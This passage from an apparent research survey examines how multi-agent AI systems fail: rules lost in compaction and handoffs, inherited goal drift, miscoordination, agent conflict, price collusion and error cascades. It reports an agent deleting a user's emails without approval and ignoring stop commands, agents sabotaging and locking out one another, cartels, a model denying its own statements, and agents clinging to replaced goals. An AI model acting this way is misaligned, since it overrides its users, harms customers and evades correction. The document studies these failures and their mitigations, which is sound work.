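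Some long runs collapse rather than decay gradually. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to how full the context was. An average drift score would hide them because most runs would look healthy.

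### What a handoff leaves out

A long task can involve more text than a model can read at once. The software around the model then compacts the context by replacing older messages with a short summary. In effect, the agent hands the task over to itself and passes on only the summary.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, described a real case in February 2026. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to wait for her approval before acting. This worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which "it lost my original instruction", as the programmer Simon Willison quotes her on his weblog. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails and Yue had to intervene physically. The agent carried on even after she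 sent new messages telling it to stop, which the loss of her original instruction does not explain.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reproduced the loss with seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, then worked through unrelated tasks before getting a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke it. After the history was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of cases. In a further test, they broke it in 78% of cases after four rounds of compaction. A summary is meant to let the current work continue, so it can easily omit an old rule that has no bearing on the current step. In a check of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

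Violations rose most for an organisation's own rules, such as spending limits, where they increased by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing personal data. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the problem also appeared in existing software. In a system built with LangGraph, a common toolkit for agents, one model broke the rule in 13 of 20 runs.

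Delegation to another agent can remove even more of the instruction. The orchestrator reads the company's full version and writes a brief for the executor, whose context holds only its role description and that brief. If the brief leaves out the matching-order rule, the executor never receives it, and a verifier working from the same brief cannot notice the omission.

An agent can also pass on a condition without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,296 cases in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that an action lacked a required approval or other condition. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality that should not delay the work. The executing agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and went ahead.

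In tests by Sun and colleagues, no executor took the forbidden action when the handoff carried the original condition unchanged. When the handoff passed responsibility for the approval to whoever came next, the condition was no longer binding in 76.7% of cases, and executors took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the condition in 97.2% of cases, but forbidden actions followed in only 31.9%. A test that looks only at final actions would therefore miss many of the weakened conditions, which the next agent would inherit. The researchers sometimes had a single response simulate several steps. They also prompted models to produce these particular kinds of handoff, so their figures show the effects of such handoffs but not how often agents write them.

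*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Facts Without Rules* (2026) examined handoffs in 36 scenarios and found that they kept facts but dropped the limits on how other agents may use those facts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also describe a study by Li and Wang that, unlike many others, includes a single-agent comparison. Loss of policy facts rose from 0% when one agent did all the work to 85% when an orchestrator delegated it. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' own experiments without an adversary, two small models broke a user's requirement in only 2.8% and 8.3% of runs when the handoffs had a fixed structure. The rate of loss evidently depends heavily on the task, the model and the form of the handoff.

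### The arithmetic of twenty handoffs

Even a small chance of losing a condition at each handoff adds up over a long chain. Suppose each handoff keeps a condition with probability 0.98. The condition survives two handoffs with probability 0.98^2, or about 96%, and twenty with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. In about a third of twenty-handoff chains, then, the last agent never learns of it. If the instruction contains five such conditions and each is lost independently, all five survive twenty handoffs with probability 0.98^100, or only about 13%.

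*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula with an assumed 3% loss per handoff, which removes 26.3% of the original intent after ten agents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured corruption in documents that 19 models edited repeatedly in simulated workflows. Even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. If that loss were spread evenly, each interaction would preserve 98.6% of the content, close to the 97% assumed in the first example, but the damage came from a small number of severe errors.

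Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the handoffs are independent, so that a condition that has survived nineteen handoffs is as likely to survive the twentieth as it was the first. This is doubtful because some conditions are more likely to survive than others, as Chen's comparison of company rules and general norms shows. Wording can also weaken from "must" to "should" to a passing mention, which makes the condition more likely to be lost at the next handoff.

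Agents that share a model also share its flaws, so if twenty of them pass on a rule, their errors are not independent. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that the models' biases pulled the texts towards particular levels of positivity, difficulty and length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information became distorted as models translated documents through a series of languages and back. Both experiments used real model outputs, but the models were passing on texts rather than carrying out delegated work.

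The table shows how much the assumptions matter over twenty handoffs.

| Assumption | Chance that the last agent works with the condition |
|---|---|
| Each handoff keeps it with probability 98% | 67% |
| Half of all conditions are never lost, and each handoff keeps the others with probability 96% | 72% on average, 44% for the fragile half |
| The probability is 98% for ten handoffs, then 95% as the wording wears down | 49% |
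| The probability is 98%, and the operators restate the original goal at handoffs 5, 10 and 15 | 90% |
| Every agent receives the original goal and overlooks the condition 2% of the time | 98% |

Restating the goal at each handoff helps because a condition lost at one handoff is no longer lost at all the later ones. The benefit is smaller if agents can do harm along the way. If each of twenty agents independently overlooks the condition 2% of the time, there is still a 33% chance that at least one of them will. This matters little when the agents are drafting a report that the last one will correct, but a great deal when each of them can make payments.

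Experiments support restating rules and conditions. When Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, violations fell to zero for all seven models. When Sun and colleagues restored the full condition in a set of damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss in chains to agents summarising earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss.

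Avoiding handoffs altogether is not necessarily better. A single agent that did all twenty steps would lose nothing in transmission, but it would build up a long history in which drift can set in. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a theoretical model of the tradeoff between what a handoff loses and the benefit of giving the next agent a short, fresh context.

### Drift taken over from another agent

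An agent can receive the original goal intact and still drift from it if it also receives a bad history. Suppose the company uses a cheap model for routine invoices and switches to a stronger one halfway through a batch. The new agent's context begins with the correct instruction, followed by thirty examples of the old agent violating it by making payments without checking for orders.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested for goal drift in the same simulated fund used by Arike and colleagues. Seven newer model configurations showed almost no drift over 30 steps, even with messages urging them to abandon the profit goal. The researchers then had them take over for ten steps from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, which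 lets a model work through a problem before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal.

In a longer test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered every time. The other models typically invested new money correctly but did not sell what their predecessor had bought. The equivalent in the invoice system would be a new agent that handles the next invoice properly but leaves earlier wrong payments uncorrected.

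Inherited drift depends on the setting. When the same researchers had agents order patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well after taking over. That task was simpler, which may explain the difference. The main takeover test in the fund also used a single drifting history from GPT-4o mini. It shows that drift can pass from one agent to another but gives little evidence of how often it would.

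Evidence from long runs with several agents is much weaker. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that had drifted, and that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows with artificially generated labels for correct answers and no real agents. They follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they cannot show how quickly a real group of agents would drift.

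### Do newer models drift less?

On the original test, drift was largely a weakness of older models. GPT-4o mini drifted in Menon and colleagues' experiment, but its successors hardly did. Some newer models also delegate carefully. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off weakened the condition in only 2.9% of cases and never took the forbidden action.

Other results are less reassuring. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 weakened the condition in 17.6% of cases and took the forbidden action equally often, although each figure is based on only 68 cases. After compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in 19% of Chen's cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 41%. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found that even leading models could drift from their usual assistant persona after long sessions. This drift does not show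 that the models abandoned their goals.

A model's good record may also depend on which model writes its summaries. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in Chen's main compaction test, where it summarised its own history. In a separate test, where it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rule in 53% of cases. Better models can resist persuasion and bad examples, but they cannot obey a company rule that no longer appears in their context; at best, they might suspect that something is missing and ask. Better models should therefore reduce drift within one agent more reliably than they reduce the loss of conditions when work passes between agents. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4, so the measured rates may already be higher than those of the best current systems.

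Operators would not want an agent to resist every change to its goal. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct. In one of their tests, they replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old one.

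## Why do agents fail to cooperate, fight, or cooperate when they should not?

Agents can still fail as a group when each one pursues the goals its operator gave it. Hammond and colleagues divide these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In the invoice company, two executors miscoordinate if they both pay the same invoice. Conflict would arise if one manager told an agent to pay early and collect discounts while another told a second agent to hold the cash until the due date, so each agent kept undoing the other's work. A verifier that approves everything to score well is colluding with the executor.

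### Miscoordination

Agents that share a goal can still fail to cooperate, because the goal does not specify who does what, in which order or in what format. Each agent decides these details for itself, and choices that are reasonable individually may be incompatible.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) ran the first large study of how groups of language model agents fail. They examined more than 1,600 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven popular toolkits for building them. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they found 14 failure modes in three categories. Some came from flaws in the system's design, such as vague roles or missing constraints. Others arose between agents, as when communication broke down or two agents worked from different versions of the same information. The rest were failures to check the result properly.

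Later work has shown which of these failures matter most. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a builder cannot tell from the taxonomy which of the 14 failure modes a particular design is likely to show. A common failure mode may also do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. They verified results incorrectly in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. For two other models, the gap in incorrect verification was at least 40 percentage points.

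Group discussions follow a similar pattern. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one, on subjects from medicine to finance. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both, but the successful groups corrected theirs. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed discussions and 8% of the successful ones. Enlarging a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, whereas letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. All the agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, so the best current systems may fail less often.

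Models have also become much better at working alone, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong when they work together. Programming gives the clearest evidence, because tests can show whether the combined result works. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents two different features to add to the same code and let them message each other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in only 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of one agent that wrote both. Messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would write, and worked from false assumptions about their partner's plans.

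The problem persists in a newer model. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that receive separate requests from separate developers. Some requests are complementary, so the two pieces of code must fit together. Others require changes to the same lines. For example, one developer might want a list to ignore capitalization when sorting, while another wants an option to sort in reverse. The agents have different goals, but one program can satisfy both developers, so a failure here is closer to miscoordination than to conflict. The table gives the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

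| Arrangement | Competing requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents work one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| The same, but each knows the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with messages at agreed checkpoints | 22% | 71% |

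When the single agent failed, it had nearly always written faulty code. When two agents worked at the same time on competing requests, 58% of their failures were cases where each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two versions passed both sets. Testing the agents separately would have missed these failures. On complementary requests, the two halves often merged cleanly but didn't work together, for example when one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

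The messages were usually about the right subject, but agents read them too late, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Mediratta and colleagues also gave each agent its partner's full request and told it to solve both problems together. Success on competing requests rose to 56%, but at 2.74 times the cost of a single agent, which may mean that each agent did most of the other's work.

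Taking turns recovered most of the loss at about the same cost as working simultaneously. But it works poorly for large groups, because the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other ninety-nine. The success rates on competing requests are lower than one should expect in an ordinary project, because the study included only competing pairs for which a simple merge of two correct solutions fails.

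Groups do better when their members don't depend on one another. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. The group running on the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and in the code that separate agents had also searched, it found about as many per token as they did.

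Building a program together is harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the group merged, as well as "code sharing", which is roughly the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote.

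Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the fraction merged fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because they rarely touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

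Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces, and they moved too fast for a human to follow. The merge rate therefore measures whether agents can combine their work, not its quality. Opus 4.8's approach also has a limit. If an invoice company gave each executor its own suppliers, the executors would rarely conflict, but they would still need to coordinate on an order that two suppliers had filled jointly.

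### The member who knows better

Groups can also fail to use what one of their members knows. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All four know that supplier A is cheaper and delivers sooner, but only one knows that A is about to go bankrupt. Supplier B is the right choice, but the group will choose it only if that agent shares what it knows and the others give that information enough weight.

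In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everybody in a group shares favour the wrong option, and individual members hold the facts that settle the matter. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that researchers give all the facts to one agent for comparison. If that agent chooses correctly and the group does not, the fault lies in the agents' interaction, not in their ability to reason.

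Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model with groups of four, on decisions such as hiring and buying property. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17–36%. A group that decided by a single coin toss would be right half the time. The weaker groups did worse because the shared facts favoured the wrong choice and discussion reinforced it. Groups of people fail similarly when members never mention what only they know, or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

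A correct minority of agents can fail to persuade the group even with written proof. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers share a chat and pursue common goals. In one game, some agents secretly became saboteurs for the day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message. The agent that had first spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information, and the group lost confidence in the correct records.

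Agents that check one another can miss a problem when only one of them has the relevant information. If three verifiers vote on a payment and only one has seen the supplier's cancellation notice, the other two may outvote it and approve a payment that should have been stopped.

### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can clash even if each serves its own owner faithfully, because the owners may want different things. Anthropic tested this after seeing a similar problem in real use. It told three copies of the same model to convert one Python program, each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours and enough access to the shared machine to interfere with one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

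The agents could not carry out all three instructions, since the program could end up in only one language. But none of them had been told to attack anyone, and each could have stopped to ask a person which language to use. With every model, the agents soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing.

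The conflict escalates because each defensive step gives the other agents a reason to take a stronger one. An agent installs its version, and a few minutes later another version has replaced it. Its context contains its own instruction and a record of its own work, but nothing about the other agents' instructions, so it concludes that somebody is interfering and protects its version against removal. Another agent then finds that it can't install its own version and has better evidence than before that an opponent is blocking it.

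A milder form of this appears in the programming tests by Mediratta and colleagues. When agents took turns and could see who had made earlier edits, they overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handoffs, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. In the transcripts, the agents that saw the history appeared to judge the earlier edits against their own request and replace them as failed attempts. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as a normal part of the program and built on it. Showing agents what a colleague did, but not why, can therefore make them cooperate less.

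Anthropic sorted the settlements into three kinds: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; and truce, where all the agents agreed on how to end the dispute. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Agents that made peace had usually recognised that the others were following conflicting orders. They left explanations and apologies in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" about a program it had concealed.

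The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because it reflects only how episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent locked out the others before later restoring their access. A real company could have lost data or hours of service by then. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

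Settlement by passivity has the same defect, because the most stubborn agent wins. None of the three endings shows which language the company needed.

### Collusion

Agents in a market are supposed to compete. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit, and charged all of them the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board on which they listed their goods.

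Some arithmetic shows why they did not need a private channel. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product that 120 customers will buy for up to 16. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally.

| Prices in one round | Seller A's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge 16 | 40 × 6 = 240 | 240 |
| A charges 15.90, the others 16 | 120 × 5.90 = 708 | 0 |
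| All charge 10.10 | 40 × 0.10 = 4 | 4 |

In a single round, A does best by undercutting the others. But the rivals see A's price on the board and can cut their own. If a price war follows and everyone charges 10.10, A earns 708 once and 4 in each later round. After two rounds, undercutting has earned A 712, compared with 480 from matching. After three rounds, matching is ahead by 720 to 716, and its lead grows by 236 every round after that. A still does better by undercutting in a round that everybody knows is the last, because the rivals can't punish it afterwards.

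The calculation also suggests why collusion should weaken as the number of sellers grows. With eight sellers, each gets only 15 customers and earns 90 a round by matching, while undercutting still brings in 708. Matching does not earn more in total until the eighth round.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 that set prices repeatedly. Two agents told to value long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, which is the price competing sellers would reach in a single round. Two agents that aimed only for immediate profit charged about the competitive price. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The fall from three sellers to five fits the simple calculation, but the rise from two to three doesn't.

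Differences between the sellers also affected the markup. It fell to 10% when only one of the two agents was patient, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices and so could not reliably detect undercutting. A difference in model size barely lowered the markup, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits earlier work by Fish and colleagues with the first experiments in which language model agents reached high prices although nobody designed them to collude.

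Cartels of agents also break down, as one would expect from the 708 in the table. The testing company Andon Labs runs a competitive version of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs. Claude Opus 5 also noted that fixing prices could violate US competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement.

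It is less clear whether such conduct is illegal. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. Agents that only copy prices from a public board may never make one. A threat model should still treat the conduct as a failure. If a marketplace's protected property is "sellers set their prices independently", it loses that property as soon as the agents match prices, and its customers pay more whether or not anyone agreed.

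### Cures that cause other failures

Letting agents talk to each other can reduce miscoordination, but it can also help them collude. Messages helped pairs of programming agents a little, while a private channel let the pricing agents form a cartel within three rounds. Removing the channel would not have protected customers, because the agents could still have coordinated through the public prices, and it would have deprived a cooperative team of a useful tool.

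In the hidden-fact test, agents gave too little weight to one dissenting source, but agents can also trust a source too much. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could notice the contradictions, but nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A general instruction to be more sceptical might help here, but it would also make agents more likely to dismiss a source that alone holds a decisive fact. An instruction to be more trusting would have the opposite effects.

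Training can also change whether agents cooperate or fight. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in the competitive version of Vending-Bench. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training for business tasks, and left both out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the new model still formed some cartels, but fewer, and that it did worse at the business. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation.

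Training agents to cooperate can also lead them to cooperate when they should not. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents, and that this contributed to the unsanctioned cooperation among its agents in 2026. An agent trained to abandon its own task when the group wants something else would probably not have fought over the programming language, but it might also join a group doing something it should refuse to do.

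Mixing different models has benefits and drawbacks. When Keppo and colleagues set a language model against Q-learning, an older kind of program that learns prices by trial and error, the markup fell to between 2% and 8%. In the group discussions studied by Pitre and colleagues, mixed teams less often failed to recover from mistakes than teams of identical models, but they had more communication failures. A company that mixes models to prevent collusion might therefore make them worse at working together on legitimate tasks.

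These trade-offs are not inevitable. Mythos 5 did best both at using the lone member's fact and at spotting the lying scout, where its accuracy stayed near 85%. An agent that judges evidence better can make fewer errors of both kinds, whereas making it more or less trusting in general only swaps one kind for the other. Training can also target collusion more narrowly. In *PROVE* (2026), collusion meant that two agents both accepted something without the log that would support it. Before training, all ten test sequences settled into this behaviour. Afterwards none did, and nine of the ten contained no collusion at all. The agents still solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before. Ten sequences with one pair of agents are a small sample, but they are evidence that preventing collusion does not always make agents worse at their work.

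### How far the experiments carry over

Most of these tests create the conditions for failure on purpose. The programming tasks contain clashes, the shared facts in a hidden profile always favour the wrong answer, and the three conversion orders could never all succeed. The tests can show that a failure is possible, how it unfolds and which models handle it better, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary company, where most tasks don't clash and most shared facts support the right answer.

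Anthropic also used copies of a single model in each group, and copies given similar instructions tend to make identical choices. Real markets and workplaces will often contain agents from several developers, with different instructions and histories. That variety could make collusion harder, as Keppo and colleagues found for some differences between sellers. It could also make truces harder, because the agents would have less in common.

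The AI Village is a less artificial setting. Kozobarich describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day on goals lasting one to three weeks. In one case, the agents were discussing how to use a tool for asking humans to carry out physical tasks. One suggested a scavenger hunt, and the others praised the idea and added to it. Five minutes later, the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and an event that followed the sun through 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the earlier ones, but the project grew too large and failed. Nobody had built a conflict into the task, so the episode suggests that coordination can fail without one. However, the Village has no control group, and a single agent might have produced an equally absurd plan.

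*Who Leads and Who Collects* reviews research which found that margins at German petrol stations rose where both of two local rivals had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This is some evidence from a real market, though not about language models, and it fits the laboratory finding that high prices depend on how both sides respond. Keppo and colleagues say that language models have not been setting prices long enough to produce comparable data.

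Even in the laboratory, small changes in how agents are set up can reverse the result. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer, which should push prices down towards cost. Agents that chose one price per round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, stated how likely they were to charge each possible price. When these agents competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level, because each failed attempt at a high price made them less likely to try it again. A marketplace that tested a model only in the second setup would not find out that agents using it could keep prices high in the first.

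## Why can one mistake become every agent's mistake?

A group of agents can fail because they all make the same mistake, not only because their choices don't fit together. Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice system reads €1,250.00 as €125,000 and writes the wrong amount to the shared memory. The executor pays that amount, and the verifier approves the payment because it matches the memory. In an error cascade like this one, the other agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it.

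Now suppose each agent reads the original invoice itself, but all three run on the same model, which tends to overlook faint decimal points. They all arrive at €125,000 without having influenced one another, which is called a correlated failure.

Both cases end with three agents agreeing on a wrong number. An investigator can tell them apart by checking whether each agent had seen the number before using it, or by rerunning the agents with no contact between them, which stops a cascade but not a correlated failure. Limiting what agents pass to one another therefore helps only against cascades.

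### From one mistake to a false consensus

A cascade starts when one agent bases its work on another agent's wrong result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent moves workers from other products, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A human colleague might have questioned the forecast. The later agents make no new mistakes, so checking each agent's step separately would find nothing wrong after the forecast.

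Repetition then makes the error look better supported. Each agent restates the number in its own output, and the software copies that output into other agents' contexts. The next agent may see 105,000 in a forecast, a purchase order and a production plan, which look like three separate sources but all trace back to one misread chart.

Repeating an error can lead a group of agents to a false consensus. Language models tend to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues describe a feedback effect in which each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest. The group can become certain of a claim that none of its members was very confident about at first. Voting has the same weakness if agents can see one another's votes.

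### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat an error as an infection and follow a single false claim through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The group has reached false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

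Let p_i be the probability that agent i holds the error in one round. In the next round it is

(1 − d) × p_i + (1 − p_i) × [1 − ∏(1 − q × p_j)]

The product ∏ runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The number q is the chance that an agent adopts the error from a single exposure, and d is the chance that an agent drops the error during a round. The first part of the formula covers an agent that already holds the error and keeps it, and the second part covers an agent that picks it up.

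The researchers estimated q at 0.37 for five agents that all read one another. If one agent holds the error, each of the others has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round. If two hold it, the chance is 1 − 0.63², or 60%, and if four hold it, the chance is 84%. In the model, every repetition is a separate chance to persuade, although a careful reader would give little weight to a second copy from the same source.

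In the model, a small error grows only if q × ρ is greater than d. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly the connections multiply a signal as it circulates. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. In the fully connected group, q × ρ is 1.48, far above the estimated d of 0.025, so the error's reach at first grows by a factor of about 2.5 each round.

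This condition doesn't work for a one-way chain of agents. No information returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the condition never predicts growth, yet an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The evidence for the estimates is also thin. The researchers planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and recorded how many repeated it over five rounds. The model fit the results closely, but it had two adjustable parameters and only four points to match for each pattern of connections. Copying a codeword also differs from believing a claim, because a codeword can't be false. Agents therefore had little reason to drop it, which may be why the estimates of d were close to zero.

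### What happened to a planted error

The main experiment used a more realistic error, an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues tested groups of three or four agents in six common toolkits, putting the notice in one agent's standing instructions in each group. Every agent eventually adopted the error in five of the toolkits, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

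These figures probably overstate how easily an honest mistake would spread. Models are supposed to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent had good reason to believe the notice. In a separate test, the researchers put a false claim into an ordinary message. A plainly stated claim seldom reached the group's final result, although it did in 47% of runs when agents in the toolkit MetaGPT solved mathematics problems. With authoritative wording such as "per company policy", the claim reached it in 85–100% of runs in five toolkits and in 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

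An agent's own mistake usually enters the group through an ordinary message, so the plain version is the closer comparison. But agents can also state mistakes with unearned authority. An executor that adds "checked against the purchase order" to a wrong amount makes the amount more persuasive, even without any intent to deceive.

Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it was a weak defence. Across three kinds of planted message, the final result was free of the error in only 32% of runs. An agent that has accepted a false premise will probably check its work against the same premise. Software that split messages into separate claims, compared them with confirmed ones and blocked those that conflicted worked better. It kept the error out of 89–94% of final results, depending on how strictly it checked. When the researchers removed its ability to block, the figure fell to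 3%.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, the group had produced one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. This measure rises with delay almost by definition, so it shows that a late correction leaves more to clean up, but not that agents resist it more.

### Which connections matter

How far an error spreads can depend more on where it starts than on its content. Xie and colleagues planted the same error in either the central agent or a worker in LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits where a central agent directs the others. The error reached every agent in both toolkits when it started in the central agent. When it started in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could spread further only if the central agent adopted it.

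The number of connections between agents also affects how often one agent's mistake changes the group's answer. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a group had answered correctly and forced one agent to give a wrong answer. The researchers started with every agent connected to every other agent, then removed links at random until only a chain remained. The wrong answer changed the group's answer most often when all the agents were connected to each other, and the chain reduced this effect by up to 19%.

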